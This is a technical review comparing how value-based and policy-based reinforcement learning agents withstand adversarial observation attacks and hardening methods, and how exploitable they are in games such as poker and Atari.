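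An image classifier learns from a different loss, which keeps falling as the score of the correct label rises above the others. Policy-gradient methods similarly keep raising the preference for an action relative to the rest when it turns out well. If an agent with two actions takes the better one 99% of the time, its preferences for them differ by ln 99 ≈ 4.6.

The size of the gap matters because it limits how far an attacker must go. Suppose that a change of size δ in the input can move each output by at most Lδ. The attacker can then switch the top action only if

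δ ≥ gap / (2L)

If both agents had the same L, the agent with the gap of 4.6 would be safe against changes more than 500 times larger than those the agent with the gap of 0.008 would be safe against.

This argument is weak because it assumes that L is the same. Multiplying all of a network's outputs by 100 makes both the gap and L 100 times larger, so the network is just as easy to fool. A policy network with widely spaced preferences may also have preferences that change sharply from one picture to the next.

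Some experimental evidence supports the argument, though it doesn't come from a comparison with policy-based agents. A 100-step attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.005 made a DQN agent playing Pong choose a randomly selected wrong action every time. The same attack made an image classifier with a similar network produce the selected wrong label only 15% of the time. This fits the explanation, but recognising objects in photographs is also a very different task from playing Pong.

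If the loss function is the cause, sampling actions using the same values would not help much. When the values of two actions differ by 0.008, an agent using softmax at temperature 1 takes the better action 50.2% of the time. An attack can hardly change its behaviour, but the agent plays almost at random. At temperature 0.002, it takes the better action about 98% of the time, but an attacker who swaps the two values reduces that to about 2%. A greedy agent would do only slightly worse, because it would switch actions completely.

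### Deterministic and stochastic agents in robot tasks

*A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms* (Liu, Lee and Sarkar, 2024) compares five algorithms that all learn a policy. PPO, TRPO and SAC learn stochastic policies, while DDPG and TD3 learn deterministic ones. The comparison excludes DQN because the actions are continuous, so it provides little evidence about value-based methods. It is more useful for judging whether a stochastic policy makes an agent harder to attack.

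The agents controlled five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: Ant, HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Walker and Hopper. None had been trained to resist attacks. Liu and colleagues used six random seeds, ran 100 episodes for each, and measured the change in reward as a percentage of the agent's reward without an attack.

The first experiments used simple perturbations that require no knowledge of the network. These add values to the agent's observations or actions, following rules that set their size and direction. Pushing each number towards the opposite sign usually did the most damage, and pushing it further from zero did the least. Small changes to observations did more harm than small changes to actions. Beyond a certain size, altering the observations further made little difference, but larger changes to the actions kept lowering the reward.

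TD3 (deterministic) and SAC (stochastic) held up best under the simple perturbations. DDPG (deterministic) did worst, but much of its poor result came from Ant, the robot with the largest observation. Without Ant, the worst algorithm was TRPO (stochastic).

The difference between DDPG and TD3 is especially informative because both are deterministic but they train differently. Liu and colleagues suspect that TD3 and SAC benefit from using two Q-networks, which reduces overestimation of values. They also point out that SAC has an entropy bonus and that TD3 adds noise to actions when it computes its training targets, which may work like mild training against attacks. They did not test either idea.

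They then used three white-box attacks. Two of them, FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD), falsify observations. PGD repeats the gradient step, here 25 times, and keeps the total change within the limit. The third attack uses gradients to disturb the agent's actions.

Which algorithms were most sensitive depended on the attack. Under the two observation attacks, most performed about equally, but DDPG and TD3 were the most sensitive. This was less clear when Ant was excluded. Under the action attack, SAC lost a large part of its reward even when the disturbance was small, while the other algorithms were similar to one another. Liu and colleagues say they do not know why SAC was so sensitive.

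The paper's summaries of TD3 disagree. In the discussion of the results, TD3 is described as the most robust algorithm under both simple and white-box attacks, but in the conclusion it is listed among the most sensitive to white-box attacks on observations. Part of the disagreement may arise because the discussion averages all three white-box attacks, while the conclusion refers only to the two on observations. The results for TD3 do not support a simple ranking.

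Deterministic policies looked somewhat worse under the white-box observation attacks, where an advantage for stochastic policies would be most likely to show. But the attacks had different aims for different algorithms. Liu and colleagues had the attacker raise the loss that each algorithm uses to train its policy. In DDPG and TD3, that loss comes directly from a learned Q-function, so the attacker was looking for changes to the observations that lower the agent's expected return. PPO and TRPO use a different kind of loss, which may be a poorer guide to what would hurt the agent.

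### Five differences between the agents

When two algorithms respond differently to an attack, the cause may be any of five things:

- the loss function they learned from
- how well they play
- their network
- the objective of the attack
- their action rule

The network alone can make a large difference to how easy an agent is to attack. Behzadan and Munir describe experiments by Pattanaik and colleagues with two value-based agents on simple tasks, balancing a pole and driving a car up a hill. One agent used a deep network. The other computed its values from radial basis functions, which respond to how close the input is to certain fixed points, and was much harder to attack.

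An agent that plays badly may also appear robust because it has little reward to lose. For example, an agent that picks its actions at random, whatever it sees, scores the same on average with or without falsified observations. Lin and colleagues suggested the opposite pattern, in which the stronger agent is harder to fool. Agent strength can therefore distort a comparison in either direction, and reporting the percentage of reward lost does not fully correct for it.

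Attacks with the same nominal size, ε, can also differ in actual size. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested DQN, PPO and SAC on a moon-landing game and a motorway driving task. They limited the change to each input value separately for agents with discrete actions, such as DQN, but limited the overall length of the change for agents with continuous actions, such as SAC. The landing game has eight input values, so at the same ε the first limit allows a change up to √8 ≈ 2.8 times as long as the second. In the driving task, which has 25 input values, it can be five times as long. If DQN does worse than SAC at the same ε, this difference alone might explain it. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling their three limits to match.

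How the agents choose their actions is the difference that matters most for the question of randomness, but it is also the least documented. Huang and colleagues say that DQN acted greedily but not how the other two agents chose their actions. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues say whether their stochastic agents sampled actions during the attacks. If those agents always took their most likely action, these experiments compared only deterministic agents, and randomness during play cannot explain any of the differences in the results.

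### Testing one network with both action rules

An experimenter could isolate the effect of the action rule by training one network and attacking it twice, once while it acts greedily and once while it samples. Ideally, they would do this with both a DQN network and a PPO network. If sampling protects agents, both networks should keep more of their reward when they sample. If DQN's weakness comes from its loss function, DQN should do worse than PPO under either rule.

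In theory, sampling may help somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues showed that a policy whose action probabilities change little under attack can lose only a limited amount of reward. But sampling can reduce reward when nobody is attacking, so the experimenter would have to report scores with and without an attack. For DQN, they would also have to choose a temperature, and a single value might not suit every state.

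The attack must suit each agent's rule for choosing actions. In the earlier state with true values (1.0, 0.9, 0.2), suppose the attacker can shift each of the agent's estimates by up to a set limit. A greedy agent is vulnerable only to a change that gives a different action the highest estimate. A sampling agent is also vulnerable to changes that make bad actions more likely without giving them the highest estimate. The table shows each agent's average return under the allowed change that harms it most.

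| Largest shift in each estimate | Greedy agent earns | Softmax agent at temperature 0.1 earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.46 |

(A shift of 0.05 in each of the first two estimates makes them tie, so with a limit of 0.10 the attacker can swap them.)

Which agent does better depends on the size of the attack. With a limit of 0.35, the attacker cannot make action 3 rank above action 1, so the greedy agent never takes action 3, while the softmax agent takes it 21% of the time. With a limit of 0.45, the attacker can make action 3 rank first. The greedy agent takes it every time, and the softmax agent about two-thirds of the time. A test at a single attack size could therefore favor either agent, depending on the size chosen.

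An unsuitable attack would hide the difference. Suppose the attacker uses the loss from the Atari experiment to make action 1 as unlikely as possible. The best attack then lowers the first estimate and raises the other two. With a limit of 0.45, action 2 ends up with the highest estimate, and both agents earn about 0.90. The experimenter would conclude that the two rules are equally safe, although a better attack would reduce the greedy agent's reward to 0.20 and the softmax agent's to 0.46.

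In a real task, one way to find a suitable attack for each rule is to train a separate adversary to minimize the reward of each version of the agent. Each adversary should have white-box access to the agent. The sampling agent's scores will usually vary more from game to game, so ten games per policy might be too few to detect a modest difference.

A limited search of research papers, including searches restricted to 2025 and 2026, found no study that ran this test. The closest work covers only attacks on stochastic agents. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* that attacks aimed at a single sampled action have only a limited effect on the agent's overall action probabilities, particularly when actions are continuous. If so, experiments with such attacks may have made stochastic agents look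 safer than they are.

Duan and colleagues instead use PGD to move the whole distribution as far as possible from the original. They measure how far it has moved by the Bhattacharyya distance, which for discrete actions is

−ln Σₐ √(π(a) π′(a))

The distance is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they overlap less. Even this attack may not be the most harmful, because the distance does not depend on rewards. In the example with a limit of 0.45, pushing the softmax agent towards action 2 gives a distance of 0.63 and leaves it with an average reward of 0.90. Pushing it towards action 3 gives a smaller distance, 0.53, but cuts its average reward to 0.46.

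## Experiments that train each kind of agent to resist attack

You can also test whether fixed action choice makes an agent vulnerable by keeping the action rule and changing the training. If the greedy rule were enough to make DQN easy to attack, training could not help much, because a hardened agent (one trained to resist attack) would still act greedily. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2020. On Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 lowered an ordinary DQN agent's score from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest. Their hardened DQN agent, which was just as deterministic, scored 21 with and without the attack. So a greedy agent can resist attack, at least in a simple game when the changes are small.

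### Practising under attack

Attacking an agent during training is the obvious way to harden it, but it often fails. When Zhang and colleagues attacked half of the training frames on Pong, DQN scored only 10 without an attack and still scored −21 with one. PPO did even worse on Hopper, where agents trained this way barely learned the task. Without an attack, ordinary PPO scored 3168, but an agent attacked on half of its training steps scored 174, and one attacked on every step scored 6.

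### Three penalties

Zhang and colleagues instead train the agent on true observations and add a penalty to its loss. The penalty measures how much the worst permitted falsification of those observations would change the agent's behaviour. It is based on their theorem that an attack can reduce the agent's reward only by a limited amount if it barely changes the action probabilities. Each algorithm needs its own version of the penalty.

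PPO draws continuous actions from a bell curve with centre μ(s) and spread σ. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the curves at the true state s and the falsified state ŝ. If the spread is the same at both, the divergence for a single action number is

(μ(ŝ) − μ(s))² / (2σ²)

The total variation distance is at most the square root of half this number. In the earlier example with a spread of 0.1 and a shift of 0.02, this limit is 0.1, slightly above the actual distance of 0.08.

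DDPG's policy is deterministic, so its penalty uses a version of the policy with added noise and equals a constant times the distance between the actions at s and ŝ. This is almost the same requirement as for PPO. Both penalties discourage the agent's mean action from changing between s and ŝ, and neither encourages the agent to act more randomly.

DQN's penalty keeps the top action on top. Let a\* be the action with the highest value at the true state. The penalty is

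max { Q(ŝ, best other action) − Q(ŝ, a\*), −c }

where c is a small positive number. Suppose c is 0.1 and the worst falsified observation gives a\* a value of 0.90 and another action 0.95. The penalty is 0.05, and training pushes the two values apart until a\* leads by 0.1. After that the penalty stays at −0.1 and has no further effect. This shape is called a hinge.

All three penalties require a search for the worst ŝ. This can be done with repeated gradient steps, with random noise added for PPO and DDPG. PPO needs the noise because the gradient of its penalty is zero at ŝ = s, so the search could not move from there without it. Gradient steps may still miss the worst observation. Convex relaxation instead replaces the network with a simpler approximation that gives an upper limit on the penalty over all permitted observations, and training lowers that limit.

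### The scores from 2020

The table gives average rewards from the 2020 paper, under the strongest of five attacks for PPO and DDPG and under PGD for DQN. The ranges cover the two ways of searching for ŝ.

| Agent and task | Largest change | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Hardened, no attack | Hardened, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong | 1/255 | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 |
| DQN, Freeway | 1/255 | 34 | 0 | 30 to 34 | 24 to 30 |
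| DQN, BankHeist | 1/255 | 1308 | 56 | 1235 to 1245 | 1006 to 1232 |
| PPO, Hopper | 0.075 | 3168 | 733 | 3523 to 3704 | 1224 to 1403 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 0.05 | 4620 | 914 | 4487 to 4912 | 2076 to 2468 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 0.075 | 3302 | 606 | 3068 to 3128 | 1202 to 1609 |
| DDPG, Walker2d | 0.05 | 1870 | 790 | 3318 to 4540 | 1210 to 1986 |

You can't conclude from the table that hardened DQN is safer than hardened PPO. The games have different scoring, a change of 1/255 in a pixel is not comparable to a change of 0.075 in a joint reading, and the attacks differ.

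PPO and DDPG are easier to compare because they controlled the same two robots under the same five attacks with the same limits. On Hopper, hardened PPO kept 33% to 40% of its reward and hardened DDPG kept 38% to 52%. On Walker2d, PPO kept 46% to 50% and DDPG kept 36% to 44%. DDPG, which has a deterministic policy, therefore did better on Hopper and worse on Walker2d. The figures are also noisy. The hardened DDPG agent that averaged a reward of 1986 on Walker2d had a standard deviation of 1993 across episodes.

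### Stronger attacks on hardened agents

A weak attack can make a hardened agent, or even ordinary PPO, look robust. On Walker2d, ordinary PPO earned 4620 without an attack and 4469 under an attack that moved its action distribution as far as possible, but only 914 under an attack called Robust Sarsa. In Robust Sarsa, the attacker first learns a Q-function for the fixed agent, then searches for observations that make the agent choose low-valued actions.

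In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an even stronger adversary. It doesn't need access to the agent's network, but it must be able to run the agent many times. Two simulated robots that stopped moving under the Robust Sarsa attack moved backwards under the learned adversary and earned large negative rewards. The adversary also reduced the reward of PPO agents hardened with the 2020 penalty.

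Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the agent and the adversary in turns. Unlike the failed training under attack, this method uses a stronger adversary that keeps adapting to the agent. They also found that agents with a memory could be more robust than those without. The alternating method did better than the penalty alone on some tasks, and combining the two gave the best results.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) likewise notes that early hardening methods were not robust enough against stronger attacks. It describes a later adversary, PA-AD, that has two parts. One looks for the direction in which to mislead the agent's action, and the other computes a change to the observation that pushes the action that way.

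### Training on the largest error

The hinge penalty discourages DQN from changing its action under attack, but it can interfere with learning the right action because it also helps preserve a preference for a bad one. In 2024, Li and colleagues proposed CAR-DQN (consistent adversarial robust DQN), which uses a single objective for playing well and resisting attack. They based this objective on their argument that an agent is robust only if the largest error in its action values is small.

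An agent can't measure that error, because it doesn't know the true values Q\*. It can estimate its Bellman error, the bracket in the Q-learning update. Let e be the largest error in the values and b the largest Bellman error. One Bellman update leaves Q\* unchanged and shrinks the largest distance from it to at most γe. The original estimates are at most b away from the updated ones, so

e ≤ b + γe, and therefore e ≤ b / (1 − γ)

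With γ = 0.99 and b = 0.001, no value can be wrong by more than 0.1. Li and colleagues prove that a small average Bellman error gives no such guarantee in general.

Checking every state is impossible, so CAR-DQN approximates the largest error in batches of past experience:

1. For each step in the batch, it looks for the falsified observation ŝ that maximises |r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(ŝ, a)|. The reward and next state come from the true state, because nobody knows what would have followed from ŝ.
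2. It gives steps with larger errors more weight, using a softmax with temperature λ. At λ = 0 only the worst step counts, and at very large λ all steps count equally.

On the Atari game RoadRunner, minimising the ordinary average Bellman error gave an agent that scored 43,795 without an attack and 0 under attack. CAR-DQN with λ = 1 scored 49,500 and 48,230. Li and colleagues take this as support for their theory, but their own tests of λ suggest a narrower explanation, that most of the protection comes from searching for the worst observation at each step, which the ordinary loss doesn't do. The agent still scored 36,760 under attack with all steps weighted equally, and 24,540 with only the worst step counted, so concentrating on the worst steps helps up to a point.

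Li and colleagues (2025) also attacked these agents with larger changes than the agents had faced in training. The table gives scores on RoadRunner under PGD. All the hardened agents trained against changes of up to 1/255 and used a form of convex relaxation. RADIAL-DQN, an earlier method, trains on computed limits to how far the values can move.

| Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
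| Ordinary DQN | 41,492 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DQN with the 2020 penalty | 46,372 | 44,960 | 20,910 | 3,074 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 46,224 | 45,990 | 42,162 | 23,248 |
| CAR-DQN | 49,398 | 49,456 | 28,588 | 15,592 |

CAR-DQN did best against perturbations of the size it had trained for, but RADIAL-DQN did better against larger ones. On Pong, both still scored the maximum of 21 under PGD attacks of size 5/255, while DQN with the 2020 penalty fell to −19.6. All of these agents choose actions greedily, so the large differences between them come from training.

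### The same idea for PPO

The 2025 paper also applies the method to PPO. At each step, CAR-PPO searches for the observation that most reduces PPO's training objective, and it gives more weight to the steps where the harm is greatest. Li and colleagues tested it with six attacks, including PA-AD and the learned adversary of 2021. The table gives the reward under whichever attack did the most harm. The table's CAR-PPO agents were trained with PGD.

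| Robot | PPO, no attack | PPO, worst attack | PPO with 2020 penalty, worst attack | CAR-PPO, no attack | CAR-PPO, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 | 79 | 1286 | 3711 | 1652 |
| Walker2d | 4622 | 336 | 997 | 4755 | 4303 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 | −213 | 1443 | 5053 | 4860 |
| Ant | 5381 | −3107 | 2355 | 5029 | 3099 |

On HalfCheetah, CAR-PPO kept 96% of its reward under the worst attack. Ordinary PPO's reward fell below zero on two of the robots, so learning a stochastic policy gave it little protection against a strong adversary.

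The method is sensitive to λ, though. On Walker2d, the best of three settings scored 4303 under the worst attack, while the other two scored 1098 and 1362. The published comparison uses the best setting in nearly every case, so someone who cannot test against these attacks beforehand might get a much weaker agent.

These results are among the strongest found for either kind of agent in a limited search, which turned up no comparable attack scores from 2026. They don't allow a fair comparison between value-based and policy-based methods, because the agents faced different attacks. The DQN agents faced only two, both designed only to make the preferred action less likely. The PPO agents also faced adversaries trained to minimise their reward. The DQN agents might do worse against such adversaries, except where a proof rules it out.

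### Action certificates

An action certificate is a proof that the agent's action will stay the same if an observation changes by no more than a set limit. It covers every attack within that limit, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

For a greedy agent, one method starts with the range of each input and computes the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer. If the lowest possible value of the top action is above the highest possible value of every other action, the agent's choice cannot change.

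The computed ranges can be too wide. Suppose input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and input y lies between 0.1 and 0.3. Action A has the value 2x − y, which ranges from 0.5 to 1.1. Action B has the value x − y + 0.1, which ranges from 0.2 to 0.6. The ranges overlap, so this method gives no certificate. But A minus B is x − 0.1, which is at least 0.3, so A always has the higher value. A missing certificate therefore doesn't mean an attack exists. DQN with the 2020 penalty and a PGD search had no certified actions on Pong but still scored 21 under attack at 1/255.

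Zhang and colleagues used convex relaxation to certify every action in their test games of Pong, so no attack within the limit could have changed those games' scores. In the 2025 tests, CAR-DQN had certificates for 98.6% of its actions on Pong and 76% on RoadRunner. A share below 100% is a poor guide to the final score, because a single wrong action can lead the agent into situations that nobody has checked.

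An agent can also use the ranges to choose its action, instead of following the greedy rule. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes an earlier method, CARRL, that picks the action with the highest guaranteed value. If action 1 is worth between 0.3 and 1.7 and action 2 between 0.8 and 1.0, CARRL takes action 2. This rule is more cautious than the greedy rule, but it is still deterministic.

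### Networks with a built-in limit

A gap between the top two values protects an agent only if small changes to the input cannot change the outputs much. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, build this limit into the network. Their method, SortRL, uses a 1-Lipschitz network, in which no output can change by more than the largest change to any input.

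Each unit adds an adjustable number to each of its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them by size and computes a weighted sum. The weights are fixed and nonnegative, and they add up to at most 1. None of these steps can increase the largest change made to any input, so a stack of layers can't either. The earlier condition for switching the top action, δ ≥ gap / (2L), then applies with L = 1, so an attacker who can change each input by up to ε cannot switch the action if the gap is more than 2ε. At ε = 1/255, a gap of 0.008 is enough, and you can read the gap directly from the output.

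This network is hard to train by ordinary reinforcement learning, so Nie and colleagues first train a normal agent and record its actions. They then train the network to copy those actions and to widen the gap where it is too small. They report better robustness than earlier methods, especially against large changes. The first agent can come from any deep reinforcement learning algorithm, value-based or policy-based. The guarantee is the same either way because it depends only on the final network, which always takes its top-scoring action.

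### Guarantees for agents that act randomly

A stochastic agent may take different actions even when nobody attacks it, so a certificate can only limit how much an attack changes its action probabilities. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions by softmax and takes the first with probability 0.9. If no permitted attack can move either preference by more than 0.1, an attack can change the ratio of the two probabilities by a factor of at most exp(0.2) ≈ 1.22, so the first action keeps a probability of at least 0.88.

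Unlike a greedy agent's certificate, this one does not disappear when two actions are nearly tied, but it weakens over time. If the total variation distance is at most 0.02 at each step, the attacked agent can be matched with an unattacked one so that they take the same action with a probability of at least 98% at each step. The probability that they make all the same choices over 100 steps is then at least 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. A greedy agent with a certificate at every step is certain to make the same choices as it would without an attack.

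For continuous actions, the counterpart is a limit on how far an attack can move the action, or the centre of the bell curve from which the action is drawn. Zhang and colleagues computed such limits for DDPG and found that they were a few times smaller after the agent was trained to resist attack.

Deliberate randomness can also provide a guarantee about the whole return. In randomised smoothing, the agent adds random noise to each observation before it acts. Even if its network is deterministic, the resulting policy is stochastic. An attacker who shifts the observation slightly, without knowing the noise, changes the distribution of what the network receives only slightly. The 2026 paper by Li and colleagues describes a proof by Kumar and colleagues that the worst case is no worse than putting the attacker's whole budget into one number at the first step. If the agent succeeds with probability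 p under noise of spread σ, and the attacker's changes over the whole episode have a total length of at most ε, the probability of success under attack is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a number below x. For p = 0.95, this guarantees 87% when ε is half of σ and 74% when they are equal.

The 2026 paper extends such guarantees from the average return to a measure that also penalises variation. Training an agent to avoid risk generally raised the guaranteed level, particularly for larger attacks, but too much risk aversion made the agent overly cautious, which lowered the level again.

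The limit on total length makes these guarantees hard to use against the Atari attacks. Changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 picture by 1/255 produces a change of length 0.33, and doing so for 1,000 frames brings the total length to about 10.4. To guarantee even the 74%, the agent would have to add noise with a spread of about 10 to pixels that range from 0 to 1, and still succeed 95% of the time without an attack.

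## Measurements of exploitability in games

Opponents may still easily outplay an agent that is hard to mislead. Its exploitability is how much a best response gains against it. Researchers can calculate this exactly in small games but usually have to estimate it in large ones.

### Exact values

In games where the two players have different roles, researchers usually compute a best response for each role and average the results, so that any advantage of going first cancels out. Some papers add the two results instead, which doubles the figure.

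Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card. The first player bets another chip or checks. If the first player bets, the second player calls or folds. If the first player checks, the second player checks or bets, and the first player calls or folds in response to a bet. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

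Suppose the agent makes every choice by tossing a fair coin, and its opponent holds the queen and acts second. The agent bets equally often with every card, so when it bets, it is equally likely to hold the jack or the king. Calling wins or loses two chips with equal chance, for an average of 0, while folding loses one, so the best response calls. Repeating this calculation for every card and situation, starting from the last decision of the hand, gives the best response's average winnings in chips.

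| Opponent's card | Opponent goes first | Opponent goes second |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | −0.50 | −0.75 |
| Queen | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| King | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Average | 0.500 | 0.417 |

The average of the two seats is 0.458, which matches the figure in *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026), a collection of card games for training agents.

In Kuhn poker, a good deterministic agent is much less exploitable than one that chooses every action by coin toss. One such deterministic agent always checks when it goes first, then folds a jack and calls with a queen or king if the opponent bets. When it goes second, it bets or calls only with a king. A best response earns 1/6 of a chip per hand in either seat, so the agent's exploitability is 0.167. Checking the other deterministic policies shows that none has a lower exploitability. The right random policy has an exploitability of 0.

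The calculation needs the agent's probabilities in every situation that could arise, which is why exact figures used to be limited to small games. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, extended it to five games with 6 to 27 million information states each. An information state is everything a player has seen and done so far. Their program stores a policy as the probability of each sequence of the player's own actions, which takes about a thousandth of the space of the full game tree. It computes how much each of the opponent's sequences earns against that policy, then works backwards to choose the best ones. This takes about a minute or less on a modern machine.

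### Estimates from trained challengers

In larger games, experimenters freeze the agent and train a challenger to beat it, as they have done with Go programs. The challenger's average score gives only a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. If the challenger earns 0.3 points per game on average, a best response earns at least 0.3. If the challenger earns nothing, the agent may be safe, or the challenger may have learned badly.

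Ding, Su and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies in Two-Player Atari Games*, tested how close a trained challenger comes to a best response. They generated two small random games, computed the exact equilibrium of each, and trained a DQN challenger against it. The challenger earned 0.26 points in one game, compared with 0.29 for a best response, and 0.04 in the other, compared with 0.13. These gaps are small, but the games had only three and six states, and a challenger could fall much further short in a complicated game.

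Noise can also make an estimate too high. Ding and colleagues report the challenger's highest smoothed score during training, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to exceed the true average. The lower bound is reliable only if the experimenter first picks a challenger and then measures it in new games.

### Minimax-Q and the soccer game

Littman used a trained challenger in 1994 to compare two value-based methods on his soccer game. One was ordinary Q-learning. The other was minimax-Q, which learns a value for each pair of actions, a for the agent and o for the opponent. After each step, it applies the update

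Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, o) + α [ r + γV(s′) ]

V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σₐ π(a) Q(s, a, o)

The second line treats the current state as a small game, and the agent samples its action from that game's safest probabilities π.

In a hypothetical game, an attacker can stand still or move south, and a defender can guard against either. The attacker gets 0 if the defender guesses right, and otherwise gets 0.9 for standing or 0.6 for moving. An attacker using minimax-Q stands with probability 0.4 and moves with probability 0.6, which earns 0.36 on average whatever the defender does. Ordinary Q-learning, trained against a defender who guards at random, would learn values of 0.45 for standing and 0.30 for moving. Its greedy policy always stands, so a defender who notices this can guard against standing every time and hold the attacker to 0.

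Littman trained four agents for a million steps each. He used two methods, training each once against a player who moved at random and once against another learner of its own kind. He then froze the agents and trained a Q-learning challenger against each one. The table gives the percentage of finished games that each agent won. The last column gives the agent's net loss in goals over 100,000 steps against its challenger, calculated from his results.

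| Agent and training opponent | Against random player | Against hand-built player | Against its challenger | Net goals lost to challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random player | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 | 1,290 |
| Minimax-Q, another minimax-Q | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 | 1,100 |
| Q-learning, random player | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0 | 5,500 |
| Q-learning, another Q-learner | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0 | 1,200 |

Neither Q-learning agent scored a goal against its challenger. Littman attributes this to their fixed attacks, which a defender can always block. This weakness was not apparent from the results against the other two players. The Q-learner trained against another Q-learner beat the hand-built player more often than any other agent did.

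The percentages exaggerate the difference for that agent, though, because they leave out draws. Every step had a one-in-ten chance of ending the game in a draw, so each test included roughly 10,000 drawn games. The Q-learner trained against another Q-learner played only 1,200 games that didn't end in a draw, and it lost them all. Its net loss was about the same as that of the minimax-Q agents, which scored goals but conceded more. Littman found that it had learned, by luck, a perfect defence against the hand-built player. Its deterministic policy clearly ruined its attack, but as far as tests against this challenger can show, it was no more exploitable overall than the minimax-Q agents.

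Minimax-Q should have broken even against any challenger, but Littman concludes that a million steps were not enough for it to reach the optimal policy. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he recalls that he could not prove at the time that minimax-Q converges, and that the proof came later. He also points out that an uncooperative opponent may keep the agent out of much of the state space during training, so the agent plays badly when a later opponent takes it there.

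Critics also asked why the agent should stop learning before the test. An agent that keeps adapting might not need a stochastic policy, because it could change its habits whenever an opponent began to exploit them. Littman accepts this to some extent, but he warned in his 1994 paper that an opponent could deliberately teach such an agent a bad policy and then take advantage of it.

### DQN and neural fictitious self-play in poker

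Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, tested DQN on Leduc poker, which has six cards, two betting rounds and one shared card. They compared it with their own method, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP). NFSP uses Q-learning but does not rely on the greedy rule for its final policy. Each agent has two networks:

1. The first network learns action values by Q-learning. Acting on them almost greedily gives an approximate best response to how the other player has been playing.
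2. The second network learns to imitate the agent's own past best responses. If the agent has called half the time in some situation and folded the other half, this network gives each action a probability of one half.
3. At the start of each hand in training, the agent follows the second network with probability 0.9 and the first with probability 0.1.

The second network is the strategy that NFSP produces in the end. The method builds on fictitious play, in which players respond to each other's average past strategies. In two-player zero-sum games, these averages approach an equilibrium even if each best response is deterministic and easy to beat. The average has to cover all of training. NFSP diverged when Heinrich and Silver trained the second network only on recent play.

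NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06 in Leduc poker. Reddi and colleagues report 2.37 for a player who chooses uniformly at random. The definitions behind these two figures may differ by a factor of two, but that would make little difference to the comparison. DQN's greedy policy remained highly exploitable even with the best of the twelve combinations of settings that Heinrich and Silver tried.

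Heinrich and Silver also tested whether the greedy rule was DQN's only problem. They trained a second network to imitate DQN's average behaviour over time, as in NFSP, but did not let it influence play. This average did not approach an equilibrium either, which they attribute to the training data. Two DQN agents that always play almost greedily encounter a narrow range of situations, and these change abruptly whenever one agent changes its strategy. In NFSP, opponents change slowly because they mostly play their average strategies. Making a trained DQN agent act more randomly would therefore not have been enough to bring it close to an equilibrium.

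In limit Texas hold'em, a much larger game, Heinrich and Silver ran the same trained network with both action rules. Against SmooCT, a strong poker program, the version that sampled its actions lost about 50 thousandths of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) per hand, while the version that always took the most likely action lost about 20. A player who always folds loses 750. SmooCT did not adapt to its opponent, so it could not exploit predictable play, and the deterministic version may have gained by avoiding poor actions that the network still gave some probability. The result shows that an agent can score better against a particular opponent by acting deterministically, but it does not show which version was more exploitable, because Heinrich and Silver did not train a challenger against either.

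### Nash-DQN in video games

Ding and colleagues combined minimax-Q with deep networks in a method called Nash-DQN. A network estimates a value for every pair of actions in the current state. A solver then computes an equilibrium of the resulting table, and the agent samples its action from that equilibrium. The solver also supplies the value of the next state during training. Solving a small game at every step makes the method slow.

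One study trained Nash-DQN on five two-player Atari games and a volleyball game. The agents read the console's memory instead of the screen, and each game stopped after 300 steps. A DQN challenger then trained against each frozen agent for 10,000 games. The table gives the challenger's score against the best of several agents trained by each method. In plain self-play, DQN agents take turns learning a best response to each other.

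| Game | DQN self-play | NFSP | Nash-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slime Volleyball | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Boxing | 68.89 | 27.63 | −74.57 |
| Double Dunk | 5.75 | 2.61 | −0.25 |
| Pong | 4.84 | 3.59 | −1.72 |
| Tennis | 4.35 | 3.11 | −0.35 |
| Surround | 1.64 | 1.32 | 1.03 |

The high scores in the first two columns are good evidence of weakness. In Boxing, for example, self-play sometimes produced an agent that hid in a corner. This worked until a challenger learned to reach it, and then the agent lost heavily.

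The negative scores are weaker evidence of safety than they look. These games are symmetric, so an opponent can average 0 by copying the agent's policy, and a best response must average at least 0. The challenger that scored −74.57 in Boxing therefore fell at least 74.57 points short of a best response. Ding and colleagues retested the agents that had looked hardest to beat, using challengers trained five times as long. These agents remained hard to exploit in most games, but not in Double Dunk.

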